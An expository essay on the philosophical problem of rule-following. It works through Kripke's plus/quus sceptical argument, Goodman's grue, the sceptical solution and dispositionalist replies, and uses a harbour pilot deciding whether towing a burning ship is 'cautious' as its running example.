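# Whether a general principle learned from finitely many cases has a correct application to new ones

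## The question, an example and the terms it needs

In philosophy, the problem of rule-following is the question of what makes one way of applying a rule or general principle to a new case correct and another incorrect. People learn rules from a limited number of examples and then apply them to cases the examples did not include. Someone who has only added small numbers goes on to add large ones, and someone who has been careful in familiar situations tries to be careful in a strange one. There usually seems to be a right way to apply the rule to the new case. Philosophers disagree about what makes it right, and some doubt that anything does.

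The modern discussion starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) and Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes Kripke's book as the most widely discussed commentary on Wittgenstein's. Much of this literature takes its examples from arithmetic and colour words, but the same problem arises for norms such as "be cautious" or "be fair", where the answer bears on what people should do. One can ask whether anything makes one application of a norm to an unfamiliar case correct, whether its correctness must have been settled before anyone met the case, and how things would have to be for the resulting judgement to be true.

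### A ship on fire

Suppose a harbour pilot has made 40 decisions while trying to follow the principle "be cautious". She kept a tanker at anchor until the fog lifted, left a freighter at its moorings through a gale, and put off an awkward turn until slack water. In all 40 decisions, the option with the lower chance of grave loss was also the one that required the least intervention. Now a ship catches fire at the quay. Towing it out carries a 2% chance of grave loss, leaving it there carries a 15% chance, and everyone involved accepts both figures.

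Two versions of her principle fit her *record*, the finite set of her past applications of it, because both gave the same verdict in all 40 cases. But if the principle is "choose the lower chance of grave loss", she should tow the ship, and if it is "intervene least", she should leave it. The pilot and a colleague can therefore know the whole record, agree about the fire, and still disagree about whether towing the ship out is the cautious thing to do.

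A longer record, even one of forty thousand decisions, would not have helped as long as the safer option was always the one that intervened least. More varied cases would help a little. If she had once moved a ship to reduce a risk, that case would have ruled out "intervene least", but other principles would still fit the record.

If we ask whether intervening is the cautious thing to do in each of ten further cases, starting with the fire, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible sequences of answers, because each case allows two. The record contains no verdict on any of the ten, so it is consistent with all 1,024. With twenty further cases, there are 1,048,576 possible sequences. Each sequence corresponds to some principle, even if only a clumsy one that lists the cases with their verdicts.

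Requiring a principle to treat like cases alike narrows the possibilities, but only once it is clear which cases are alike. Towing the burning ship resembles holding the tanker in the fog in that it is the safer option. Leaving the ship at the quay also resembles it, since in both cases the vessel stays put. Wittgenstein remarks that the use of the word "rule" and the use of the word "same" are interwoven, and the fire example shows why appealing to sameness does little to help the pilot choose.

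The count proves only that past verdicts do not logically single out the next one. To conclude that *nothing* singles it out, one must also assume that nothing else can, including the pilot's intentions, her training and the nature of caution itself. Most of the philosophical disagreement is about that assumption.

### Contrived and live rivals

A *rival principle* agrees with the whole record but gives a different verdict on some new case. Many rivals are absurd. "Choose the lower chance of grave loss up to the fortieth decision, and the higher chance from then on" fits the pilot's record, and on this principle she should leave the ship to burn at the quay. If "intervene least" is reversed in the same way, she should tow it. A rival like these, which no one would naturally adopt, is a *contrived rival*.

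The best-known example is a pupil Wittgenstein describes. The pupil has learnt to write out the natural numbers and then series such as "+2", and has done exercises and tests up to 1000. When his teacher has him continue past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher protests, and the pupil replies that he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because he accepts them all. He seems to have understood the order "+2" as other people would understand "Add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000".

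The teacher will want to say that the right step is the one she meant. Wittgenstein asks whether, in giving the order, she meant the pupil to write 1868 after 1866, 100036 after 100034, and so on without end. She did not think of all those steps. If she answers that she meant him to write the next number but one after every number, and that the steps follow from this, she is relying on what follows from a general instruction, which is what the pupil's answer has put in question.

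In arithmetic, though, the rivals are all of this strange sort. Kripke grants that "quus", his rival to addition, which departs from it once the numbers reach 57, is "absolutely wild". Wittgenstein notes that mathematicians do not argue over whether someone has obeyed a rule. Everybody already agrees on which number the pupil should have written, whatever a philosopher says about him, so an account that relies on what trained people naturally do at least yields a single answer.

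In the harbour case, by contrast, one reasonable person could take "choose the lower chance of grave loss" to be what caution meant all along, and another could think the same of "intervene least". Both readings fit ordinary speech, since people call a driver cautious for braking early and a surgeon cautious for declining to operate. The two readings are *live rivals*, meaning that trained and sensible people can end up on either side. A reply to the pupil that relies on such people agreeing therefore can't help the pilot, who has to do one thing or the other while the ship burns. This makes the problem more pressing for norms than for arithmetic, even though the logic of the count is the same for both.

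Live rivals can raise a deeper problem than an ambiguous instruction, because asking what was meant settles only some disputes. Wittgenstein says that a learner who has to guess what his teacher intends could ask, and that the teacher could and should answer him. Similarly, if the harbour authority tells the pilot that it meant the lower chance of grave loss, she has her answer about the fire. But that answer is another general phrase with live rivals of its own. The loss might be grave for the crew, for the owner or for the town, and the chance of it might be quite different over one night and over ten years. The next unfamiliar case may depend on which of these is meant. The pilot may also have adopted the principle by herself, in which case she has nobody to ask.

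### Which principle, what is cautious, and what she ought to do

Three claims about the fire are easy to run together:

- The pilot follows the principle "choose the lower chance of grave loss".
- Towing the ship out is the cautious thing to do.
- The pilot ought to tow the ship out.

Any of these can be true while another is false. The pilot may have followed "intervene least" for her whole career and misunderstood what caution is, in which case towing could still be cautious. Towing could also be cautious but wrong for her to do, for instance because the harbour master has forbidden it and she has good reason to obey him.

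The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that the answer "125" to "68 + 57" is correct in two senses. It is correct arithmetically because 125 is the sum of the two numbers, and meta-linguistically because the speaker means addition by "+". The sum does not depend on anyone's intentions, but what the speaker means by "+" depends in some way on facts about her. Similarly, 2% is less than 15% whatever the pilot thinks, but the record does not settle whether her principle directs her to the smaller figure.

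Most philosophers accept that a meaningful word applies correctly to some things and incorrectly to others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they disagree over whether meaning something by a word also obliges the speaker to use it in a certain way. If it does, and towing is cautious, then the pilot is obliged to *call* towing cautious. That obligation covers only her use of the word. Whether she ought to tow also depends on whether she has a reason to do the cautious thing.

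### What kind of doubt this is

An inspector who has only the pilot's logbook cannot tell which principle the pilot has been following. The inspector may just be missing a fact that would settle the question, but it is also possible, and more worrying, that no such fact exists.

Ginsborg (2020), in *Wittgenstein on Going On*, sets out how Kripke and others, on their reading of Wittgenstein, get from the one to the other. The pilot turns out to be in no better a position than the inspector, even though the thoughts in question are her own. When she looks back, she finds no thought about burning ships. She may remember telling herself to keep the risk down, but then the same question arises about what she meant by that phrase. Similarly, the pupil's teacher may remember meaning "every number" and still have to ask whether by this she meant every number up to 1000.

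Kripke's sceptic also grants her a perfect memory and full access to everything that has gone on in her mind. If she still cannot produce the fact that makes hers one principle rather than the other, it is not because she has forgotten it. Most commentators conclude that the sceptic's question is whether such a fact exists, and that he considers what she could know only as a way of searching for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Ginsborg has disputed this separation between what exists and what can be known.

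The worry also differs from David Hume's doubt about induction, which is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Bread has nourished people so far, so they expect the next loaf to do the same. Hume asked what reasoning supports that expectation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his answer as a dilemma. Pure reasoning cannot support the expectation, because we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature changes. Reasoning from experience cannot support it either, because such reasoning already assumes that the future will be like the past.

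Hume's doubt concerns a prediction that everyone understands and anyone can test by eating the bread. In the harbour example, the same kind of doubt would apply to the figures of 2% and 15%, which presumably rest on past fires and past tows. But even if those figures are right, no later observation of the ship will settle what "cautious" required. If the pilot tows the ship out and nobody is hurt, that does not show that towing was cautious, since reckless acts often end well.

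The puzzle about Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" falls between the two problems. Something is grue if it is examined before a certain future time *t* and is green, or is not examined before *t* and is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. The evidence seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but they lead to conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined after *t*. Kripke used the word for a different puzzle. In his version, quoted in Hacking's *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of 'Grue'* (1993), the question is who is to say that "green" did not mean grue in the past, so that one should now call the sky "green". This replaces the question of why one should not predict that grass will be grue.

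Goodman showed that it is hard to rule out "grue", and with it the pilot's reversing principle, on the ground that they mention a date. In a language whose basic words are "grue" and its mirror image "bleen", the definition of "green" has to mention a date. His solution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* describes it, is that people prefer "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that they have used it in many more past predictions. Entrenchment may well rule out contrived rivals, but it does much less against rivals that people take seriously, because people have long talked both of lowering risks and of leaving things alone.

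### Correctness, truth and objectivity

A *correctness condition* is what must hold for an application of a principle to be right, not merely seem right. The *extension* of a principle or term is the set of all cases, past and future, to which it correctly applies. Asking whether towing the ship is the cautious thing to do means asking whether towing it belongs to the extension of "cautious".

A *truth-condition* is how things must be for a claim to be true. The belief that the cat is on the mat is true if the cat is on the mat, and false if it is on the roof. The truth-condition of "Towing the ship out is the cautious thing to do" is much less obvious. It could be that towing carries the lower chance of grave loss, or that competent pilots would judge it cautious. The sentence may also have no truth-condition. Wright (1984) recalls Hume's distinction between statements that are apt to express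 real matters of fact and sentences that merely share their grammar. If the sentence about towing is of the second kind, people might still use "cautious" correctly or incorrectly by some shared standard, although no fact would make the sentence true. A sentence could therefore have correctness conditions without having a truth-condition.

An application of a principle is *objective*, in the minimal sense, if the agent's own impression that it is correct does not make it correct. Wittgenstein sets this requirement when he writes that "to think one is obeying a rule is not to obey a rule". Without it, the pilot could not make a mistake. A stronger requirement would be that a correct verdict is independent of what the whole community of pilots thinks, so that all of them could be wrong about the fire. A still stronger one would be that it is independent of human responses altogether, so that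 towing would be cautious whatever people cared about. A philosopher can accept the minimal requirement and reject both of the others.

Being *fixed in advance* means being settled before anyone has considered the new case, which is different from all of these. A court's ruling, for example, binds the losing party whatever he thinks of it, but the matter may not have been settled until the court ruled.

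### Five views

Sceptics hold that no fact about the pilot or her surroundings makes either verdict on the fire correct. Others look to her *dispositions*, meaning how she would respond in various circumstances, even ones that never occur. They hold that the correct verdict is the one she would reach under suitable conditions. A third group holds that "cautious" picks out a real property of actions, which towing the ship has or lacks whatever the pilot is inclined to say. John McDowell and philosophers close to him think that there is a correct verdict, but that only someone brought up in the practice of judging such things can see it. Others hold that the principle is *open-ended*, so that it has a correct application to the burning ship only through the judgements people make when such a case arises.

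## The sceptical view that no fact settles the new case

The main argument for scepticism about rule-following comes from Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, in which an imaginary sceptic uses it to challenge an ordinary speaker. Kripke presented it as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him. He did not claim that he accepted it or that Wittgenstein would have approved of every step, so philosophers usually attribute it to "Kripke's Wittgenstein".

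### Plus and quus

Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. (If you have, a larger number will do, because everyone's sums stop somewhere.) Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. The sceptic replies that you should have answered 5 if you wanted to use "+" as you had always used it. He suggests that you never meant addition by "+". You meant a function he calls quaddition, or "quus":

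x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Plus and quus both give 50 for 20 and 30, but for 68 and 57, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. Somebody who had worked out all 3,249 sums of two numbers from 0 to 56 would have given the correct answer for both functions every time. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes a passage in which Kripke admits that he had given himself "only a finite number of examples" of the function he had in mind.

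The sceptic accepts the arithmetic and admits that his suggestion about your meaning is no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about you must make it false, and he asks what that fact is.

He asks about the past as a tactic, because if he began by doubting what words mean today, he would have no language in which to state the doubt. But the doubt soon extends to the present, and Wright (1984) fills in the step in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*. Everything true of your mind and behaviour today will be part of your past tomorrow, and the sceptic allows you to remember all of it. If you search it tomorrow and find nothing that made "+" mean addition today, then nothing makes it mean addition today. The same reasoning applies to everyone else.

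The sceptical argument applies to ordinary words as well as to arithmetic, which is the clearest case. In *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, Verheggen recalls Kripke's example of someone who sees a table at the base of the Eiffel Tower for the first time. By "table" she may always have meant "tabair", which applies to any table that is not at the base of the tower and to any chair that is. Every table she had seen before was also a tabair, so her past use of the word fits both meanings. If the argument works for "table", it certainly works for "cautious" too.

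### What an answer would have to do

According to Kripke, any reply to the sceptic must say what fact makes it true that you meant plus and not quus. It must also show how that fact justifies your answer of "125".

A fact could predict a response without justifying it. Suppose doctors discover that an old head injury makes the pilot leave ships where they are whenever she smells smoke. They could then predict what she will do about the fire, but they would not have found a reason for her to do it or shown that she was applying a principle.

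Philosophers disagree about how much the second demand requires. Many take it to require that meaning something by a word puts the speaker under an obligation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Martin Kusch, in his book-length defence of Kripke, *A Sceptical Guide to Meaning and Rules* (2006), instead takes it to require that the speaker's state of mind guide her use of the word and that she be able to cite that state to justify her use.

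Yamada (2010), in *Rule Following*, denies that following a rule justifies anything. He imagines an SS officer who follows the rule of killing any Jews he sees. The officer breaks his rule if he spares someone, but he is in no sense justified in following it. Yamada concludes that following a rule has success conditions, and that these pose no special difficulty once we know which rule someone is following.

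He is surely right that a bad principle gives nobody a reason to act on it, but this doesn't answer the sceptic's first demand. "Intervene least" and "choose the lower chance of grave loss" have different success conditions, and the sceptic is asking what makes one of them rather than the other the principle she has been following.

### Looking for the fact

Past use cannot rule out quus, which is defined to fit all of it. Remembered thoughts about particular cases add little. Wright points out that remembering how you imagined green things, or decided what you would call the colour of some liqueur, narrows down your meaning no more than if the imagined scenes had really happened. Such memories only add to a finite stock of cases. If the pilot rehearsed ten emergencies in her head and decided what to do in each, she has 50 verdicts instead of 40, and the fire may still be unlike any of them.

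She seems to need something general, such as a further rule that tells her how to apply the first. For addition, a familiar rule is to count out x marbles into one heap and y into another, push the heaps together and count the result. The sceptic asks what she meant by "count". She has counted only finitely many heaps, so perhaps she meant "quount", which agrees with counting for all of those and gives 5 for the new heap. If she explains "count" by yet another rule, he will reinterpret the words of that rule in the same way.

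The sceptic can also reinterpret a general thought meant to exclude all the strange readings at once. Wright supposes that you remember deciding that "green" would never mean anything that requires an object to change colour at a certain date. That seems to rule out "grue". But the sceptic can say that by "colour" you meant "schmolor", which is related to grue-like concepts as colour is to green and blue, so an object that turns from green to blue on the right date has not changed its schmolor.

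The pilot's memory of telling herself to keep the risk down doesn't settle the new case, for the same reason. If she gives a rule for reading that instruction, she needs another rule for reading the first, and so on without end. If she stops at one rule and says it allows no other reading, the sceptic will ask why it can't be read differently, which is the question he started with.

A mental image cannot settle the new case either. If the pilot pictures a tanker anchored in fog when she thinks of caution, she still has to apply the picture to a ship on fire, and it shows both a vessel that stays put and a vessel kept out of danger. Some philosophers suppose instead that meaning something has a distinctive feel, as a headache does. Wright agrees with Kripke that this cannot help. You would have to remember which meaning the feeling went with, and what you meant is already in dispute. It is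 also hard to see how a feeling could determine what you should do in any number of situations.

A more promising reply appeals to simplicity. Plus is a simpler function than quus, so the hypothesis that you meant plus looks like the better explanation of your past answers. Kripke objects that simplicity can help people choose between hypotheses about what the facts are, but the sceptic denies that there is any fact here for the hypotheses to be about.

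Wright answers that Kripke's argument assumes its conclusion. The sceptic can say that no fact settles the new case only after he has ruled out the candidates, so he cannot rule one out by assuming that there is no such fact. Wright adds that people ordinarily think finite evidence can make one general hypothesis more reasonable than another, even though it never proves one. Denying this assumes that Goodman's puzzle about "grue" has no solution.

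Wright does not rest his own case on simplicity, because people rarely find out what they mean by looking for the best explanation of what they have said. James Shaw, in a chapter that Verheggen summarises, thinks regularity is part of what makes it true that someone meant addition, as well as a sign of it. On his view, you meant plus because addition is the most regular continuation of your core applications of "+". Shaw is trying to meet only the first demand, and does not try to show that your answer is justified.

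If he is right, some fact excludes both quus and the pilot's reversing principles. But regularity, like entrenchment, does little to decide between plausible rival principles. No ordinary measure of regularity seems to rank either "choose the lower chance of grave loss" or "intervene least" above the other, and choosing a measure because it ranks the right principle first would not help.

Kripke's sceptic considers other candidates for the fact that would settle the new case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten, including the speaker's dispositions and a primitive state of meaning addition, which can't be explained by anything else. The argument depends on the list being complete, and most of Kripke's critics have tried either to add a candidate or to defend one he rejected.

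Wright also objects to the sceptic's limits on what you can cite as evidence. A sceptic might doubt that you saw rain yesterday and let you cite anything except knowledge of what you perceived. You could cite damp ground, newspaper reports and your apparent memory of rain, but he could explain all of it away. He could then conclude, by the reasoning Kripke's sceptic uses, that nobody has ever perceived anything. His mistake is to insist that you work out what you saw from facts of some other kind. Kripke's sceptic makes the same demand about meaning, but Wright thinks you may be able simply to remember what you meant, as you remember what you intended.

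That seems to me a good reply about quus, since few people would hesitate to say that they never intended anything of the sort. But it works only if there is an intention to remember. The pilot may find that she never intended "the lower chance of grave loss" as opposed to "the least intervention", because she had no occasion to tell them apart.

### A promise-keeper who changes course

Colin McGinn, in *Morality and the Skeptical Paradox*, applies the argument to moral rules. He imagines a man who keeps his promises up to a time *t*, then begins to do what everyone else would call breaking them, and insists that he is following the same rule as before. His past conduct does not refute him, because it fits his version of the rule as well as the usual one. Nor does any feeling he had while keeping his promises. McGinn adds that the man's dispositions do not settle which rule he was following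 either, because someone who forgets a promise or loses track of the time has not thereby adopted a different rule.

He thinks the same problem arises for virtues. An honest person is honest now, but her honesty concerns how she acts on occasions she has never thought about. It is hard to say what in her mind today could cover those occasions. People cannot avoid the problem by giving up ordinary moral rules and trying to do the most good, since "do the most good" is also a rule.

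McGinn treats moral rules as a special case of rules in general. If he is right, the sceptical argument does not threaten morality in particular. If the argument succeeds, it also shows that no fact makes "acid" mean acid when a chemist says it, or makes "2%" mean 2% in the report on the burning ship. Anyone who wants to show that ethics is less factual than chemistry will therefore need a different argument.

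McGinn suggests that the conclusion is at least less surprising in ethics. Many people already think that someone who asks what she should do finds no fact within herself that settles the question, and has only her society's approval and disapproval to guide her. This suggestion conflates two of the claims that the harbour example separated, because the familiar view is about what people ought to do, whereas the sceptic's argument is about which rule somebody has been following.

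Even if no fact makes "keep your promises" the rule the man was following before *t*, it could still be wrong of him to abandon a friend he had promised to drive to hospital. To deny that this is a fact, the sceptic must argue that "wrong" has no settled meaning, and for that he must return to his general argument about words. McGinn does not endorse the moral sceptic and thinks there are convincing replies to him.

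The special difficulty with norms still comes from rival principles that people take seriously, and it does not depend on the sceptic's argument. But it affects what Kripke's Wittgenstein proposes next, because he relies on people agreeing about new cases.

### Agreement in place of facts

Kripke distinguishes two responses to the sceptic. One can give a *straight solution* by finding the missing fact, or a *sceptical solution* by accepting that there is no such fact and arguing that our ordinary practice never depended on one. Kripke's Wittgenstein offers a sceptical solution, modelled on the one Hume gave to his own doubts.

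Kripke's Wittgenstein asks when people may appropriately assert "Jones means addition by '+'", and what use the practice of asserting it is to them, instead of asking what would have to be the case for it to be true. The circumstances in which people may assert the sentence are its *assertibility conditions*. Roughly, they may say that Jones means addition if his answers agree with theirs in enough cases, especially simple ones, and if his mistakes are not too bizarre. If he answered 126 to "68 + 57", they could put it down to carelessness. If he answered 5, they would begin to doubt that he was adding.

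The practice is useful because people have to deal with one another. Kripke's example is a customer who hands a grocer a slip marked "five red apples". The grocer recites the numerals up to five, handing over an apple for each one. The customer can rely on a grocer who counts as he does, but would be unwise to rely on one who answered like the quadder.

This also explains how a speaker can make mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a Robinson Crusoe who has been alone since birth. If he confidently calls a blue thing "green", nobody can correct him, and whatever seems right to him is right. In a community, others may disagree with him and may eventually stop saying that he means green by the word. Kripke's Wittgenstein thinks that there is no deeper explanation of why the members of a community respond alike, and that their agreement is not a new fact that gives the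 word its meaning.

McGinn describes how the same solution would apply to morality. People may credit someone with a virtue if she behaves like those in their society who they already agree have it. On this account, the pilot counts as cautious if she acts as recognised cautious pilots do. McGinn compares this to moral relativism, since another society could recognise different examples and apply the word differently.

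Simon Blackburn objects that a community is no better off than Crusoe. Its members have also responded to only finitely many cases, and even their dispositions do not cover every case. Suppose 200 pilots have each made 40 decisions, and the safer option always required the least intervention. Both versions of the pilot's principle fit all 8,000 verdicts. If one pilot's record could not settle which principle she was following, adding 199 more records of the same kind will not settle it either.

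This is a strong objection to anyone who thinks that the community's agreement makes one principle correct. But Kripke's Wittgenstein has given up looking for something that does. He needs only that people keep responding alike to new cases, as they do with 68 + 57.

The pilots may not agree about the fire. Suppose 110 of them would tow the ship out and 90 would leave it. They all agree about the earlier cases, so each side can still say that the other means caution by "cautious". But neither can point to the community's agreement to show that the other is wrong about the fire. The pilots could decide to go by the majority, but that would be a new decision about how to use the word, and their shared practice didn't require it. The sceptical solution works best for arithmetic, where hardly anyone doubted what to say. Where people take rival norms seriously, it often doesn't settle the new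 case.

### Right against everyone

Blackburn has another objection, which applies even when everyone agrees. If whatever seems right to Crusoe is right, then the same seems to be true of the community, and nobody is left to correct it.

The sceptical view is most worrying in ethics. In a society where almost everyone thinks it fair to pay women half as much as men for the same work, one woman might say that it is unfair. She uses "fair" as everybody else does for sharing food, drawing lots and taking turns, and disagrees only about wages. If fairness is whatever the community agrees to call fair, she is mistaken, like a pupil who cannot continue a series, yet most of us would say that she is right.

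A defender of the sceptical solution can reply that the assertibility conditions require agreement only in *enough* cases, and the reformer agrees with her neighbours in most of them. They may therefore accept that she means fairness by "fair" while disputing what she says about wages. Assertibility conditions are also not truth-conditions, so Kripke's Wittgenstein does not say that paying women half is fair if and only if everyone thinks so.

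This answers the charge that the reformer does not understand the word, but it does not explain how she can be right. Later generations who come to agree with her may say she was right all along, but they would have been equally entitled to say she was wrong all along if they had kept the old view. In either case, the sceptic can point only to what people are inclined to say at the time, not to any earlier fact about fairness that makes one of these histories a discovery and the other a continued mistake.

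He could reply that a stronger kind of objectivity was never available, and that his view still lets an individual be wrong. But someone who thinks a whole society can be wrong about wages wants more than that. I find it easier to believe that the reformer could be right than that the sceptic has properly excluded every candidate on his list. The objection is strongest against the relativist version McGinn describes, in which moral rules have no validity outside a social context.

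### Can the sceptic say what he believes?

If no words mean anything, then the sentence "no words mean anything" is also meaningless. Kripke himself calls the conclusion that all language is meaningless "incredible and self-defeating". Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, who defend a different reading of Wittgenstein, dismiss it as self-refuting nihilism.

Wright thinks that the sceptic can avoid this version of the charge by stating his view more carefully. He compares it with scepticism about moral obligation. Someone who denies that there are facts about what people ought to do should not conclude that everything is permissible, because calling an act permissible means that one has no obligation to refrain from it, which is itself a claim about obligation. Similarly, a sceptic about meaning should say that talk of meaning does not state facts, rather than that words are meaningless.

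But Wright raises a more serious problem. Whether a statement is true depends on what it means and on how the world is. If there is no fact about what it means, there seems to be no fact about whether it is true. As a rough parallel, he says that if an exhibition is worth seeing partly because of how well the exhibits are presented, and good presentation is not wholly factual, then whether the exhibition is worth seeing is not wholly factual either. Since the truth of every statement depends on its meaning, the conclusion applies to all statements, including the sceptic's own statement that there are no facts about meaning, which the sceptic presumably meant to be factual.

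The sceptical solution faces a further difficulty because it relies on people associating certain assertibility conditions with "Jones means addition". They have used that sentence only finitely often, and their past uses also fit other, stranger conditions. The sceptic's argument would therefore show that no fact settles which conditions they have in mind. Wright concludes that anyone who accepts the argument has no way to limit its sceptical consequences.

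The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why it is harder to treat claims about meaning as false but useful than to treat moral claims that way. J. L. Mackie held that all moral judgements are false but that some are still useful, because accepting them helps people to cooperate. If every claim about what someone means is false but useful, there must still be a norm for when to make such claims, and people must be able to comply with it or violate it. A sceptic about all rules has denied that there are any facts about compliance, and so cannot take it for granted, as Mackie could, that their own words have meanings.

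Allan Gibbard treats claims about meaning as expressions of plans, and his view faces a similar objection. Suppose Glenn says "Let's write a fugue!" Something must make this the expression of a plan to write a fugue, rather than a plan to write a fugue before a certain date and a novel afterwards. Gibbard replies by comparing meaning with goodness. If being good consists in being pleasurable, then goodness consists in a natural property, even though the claim that it does so is an ethical one. Similarly, meaning could consist in something natural, even though the claim that it does so is normative. But anyone who answers the sceptic by naming that natural property comes close to offering a straight solution.

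### Giving up a picture of meaning

George Wilson, replying on Kripke's behalf, distinguishes two sceptical conclusions. The *basic* conclusion is that no facts of the sort the sceptic asks for make it the case that a speaker means one thing rather than another. The *radical* conclusion is that nobody ever means anything. Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts the basic conclusion but rejects the radical one.

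The step from the first to the second requires a premise that Wilson calls *classical realism*. Roughly, a word can have a meaning only if speakers have first picked out some property as the standard for all its correct uses. If that were so, and no speaker could pick out a property in this way, nobody would mean anything. But people obviously do mean things, so Wilson concludes that we should give up classical realism. On this reading, the argument refutes one picture of meaning, and someone can make it without saying that their own words are meaningless.

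This seems to me the best way to rescue the argument from self-refutation, although it makes the conclusion less sceptical. Wilson thinks that there are facts about meaning, but that what people mean by an expression gets settled only over time. Critics have replied that his view risks collapsing into subjectivism, and that the sceptic can raise the original challenge against it. If Wilson can answer them, he has shown that no property the pilot had already picked out settled her principle in advance, which leaves open whether it will ever have a correct application to the fire.

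Kusch defends Kripke more broadly, arguing that none of the objections published over the previous twenty years is decisive. He thinks many critics have misunderstood Kripke's reasoning, and that a more developed version of the position can block many of the other attacks. He also argues that many of the alternatives either fail or are Kripke's view in disguise. This would be a good defence against philosophers who quietly rely on communal agreement while claiming to have found a fact about the individual. It would not by itself help the reformer, because her complaint is about how much a community's agreement can establish.

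### The ship again

On the sceptical view, no fact makes it true either that towing the ship out is the cautious thing to do or that it is incautious, since both are claims about what "cautious" applies to.

Under the sceptical solution, people can still use the sentence. If trained pilots would generally call towing cautious, they may assert it and correct a colleague who denies it. If they are divided, as they could easily be, neither side can claim the community's support, and the pilot has to act without it. If the other pilots later agree about cases like hers, they will not have discovered what her principle required on the night of the fire.

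## The view that the agent's dispositions settle it

The pilot's record contains nothing about burning ships, but there may already be a fact about what she would do with one. If she had faced one a year earlier, she would have done something. This fact is one of her dispositions, just as a glass in its box is disposed to break if dropped. *Semantic dispositionalists* hold that speakers' dispositions determine what their words apply to, and the same proposal can be made about principles.

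### What dispositions add to a record

Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, rejects this view but explains its appeal well. Suppose people use the invented word "karatakai" for the colour of a certain fruit when it is perfectly ripe, and then see a hue that is new to them all. Their past use leaves open whether to call it karatakai. But each past use displayed only one of their countless dispositions concerning the word. Most of the others were never triggered, including some that concerned the new hue. On this view, if the speakers were disposed all along to count the hue as karatakai, then it is correct to call it that.

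Dispositions also seem able to separate the pilot's two principles, which a longer record of the same kind never could. Suppose she would tow the burning ship, and would also choose the safer option in a hundred other cases where it takes more work. Then "choose the lower chance of grave loss" describes her, rather than "intervene least", although she has never met any of those cases. Her dispositions aren't mysterious, since a psychologist could investigate them, and the answer already existed before the fire.

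Dispositionalists want to explain what it is to mean something, so their explanation can't rely on the notion of meaning. They can't say that the correct verdict is the one the pilot would give if she applied her principle properly, because they still have to explain what makes that principle hers.

### Sums too long to finish

Kripke first objects that a speaker's dispositions are also finite. Nobody is disposed to give the sum of two numbers so long that she would die before reading them. The sceptic can therefore redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for such numbers, and the speaker's dispositions will fit both functions.

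Simon Blackburn replies that ordinary dispositions have no such limit. A glass could break in infinitely many places, and we can say it is disposed to break on a planet of Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Perhaps a person is disposed, in the same extended sense, to give the right answer to an impossibly long sum.

Paul Boghossian thinks the comparison fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that we can imagine the glass on Alpha Centauri without changing the glass, but to imagine Jones answering the long sum, we may have to give her a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that does not show that Jones, as she is, has the ability to be world champion.

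Jared Warren's *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020) offers a reply that doesn't depend on anyone having a larger brain. As Guardo explains, Warren distinguishes three kinds of disposition. Someone has a *simple* disposition to give an answer if they would give it immediately. They have a *complex* disposition if they would reach it through intermediate steps, as most people would add 1,091 and 2,906 column by column to get 3,997. They have a *composite* disposition if their dispositions to take the separate steps would together yield the answer, even though they could never take all the steps.

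Adding two numbers of a trillion digits each, at one column a second, would take more than thirty thousand years. But each column contains only two digits and perhaps a carried 1, so there are only 200 different column problems (ten digits by ten, with or without the 1), and a competent adder can solve all of them. Warren proposes that these abilities to solve single columns determine the answer to the whole sum.

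This reply is better than Blackburn's because it relies only on things that Jones can actually do. It still needs a reason to count the combined result as her answer, even though she would never give one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Warren admits that his solution depends on solving the problem of mistakes.

The same device could extend the pilot's principle. If she had to choose among 10,000 ways of saving a ship, she could compare the first two, keep the one with the lower chance of grave loss, compare it with the next, and so on for 9,999 comparisons. She would give up long before the end, but she is disposed to make each comparison. However, the device can't establish whether she is disposed to compare chances of loss or amounts of intervention. That has to be evident in the individual comparisons, and the fire case involves only one.

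### Dispositions to get things wrong

Kripke's second objection is that people are disposed to make mistakes. Smith always forgets to carry, so he answers "28" when someone asks him for 19 + 19. If his dispositions determine what he means by "+", then "28" is the correct answer to the question as he understands it, and he hasn't made a mistake. Similarly, suppose the pilot would tow the ship if she had slept, but would leave it after twenty hours on duty. Leaving it seems like a mistake caused by tiredness, but a dispositionalist has to explain why the tired response is the mistaken one.

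Warren therefore counts only some dispositions. Jones means addition by "+" if she has a *stable* disposition to answer with the sum in the overwhelming majority of *normal* situations. A situation is normal if nothing interferes with her general cognitive functioning, and the disposition is stable if the proportion of other answers tends to zero as she makes more and more attempts.

Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, argues that a strange enough rival to addition can pass the test. Suppose that under this rival Jones should quadd on prime-numbered attempts (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on) and add on all the others. Primes make up 25 of the first hundred whole numbers but fewer than 8% of the first million, and the proportion keeps falling towards zero. If Jones gives the sum every time, her answers therefore depart from the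 rival in a smaller and smaller proportion of cases, and they fit it as stably, in Warren's sense, as they fit addition. Berg draws on a more general argument about time by Guardo (2023), who thinks dispositionalism would fail even if it could meet all of Kripke's objections.

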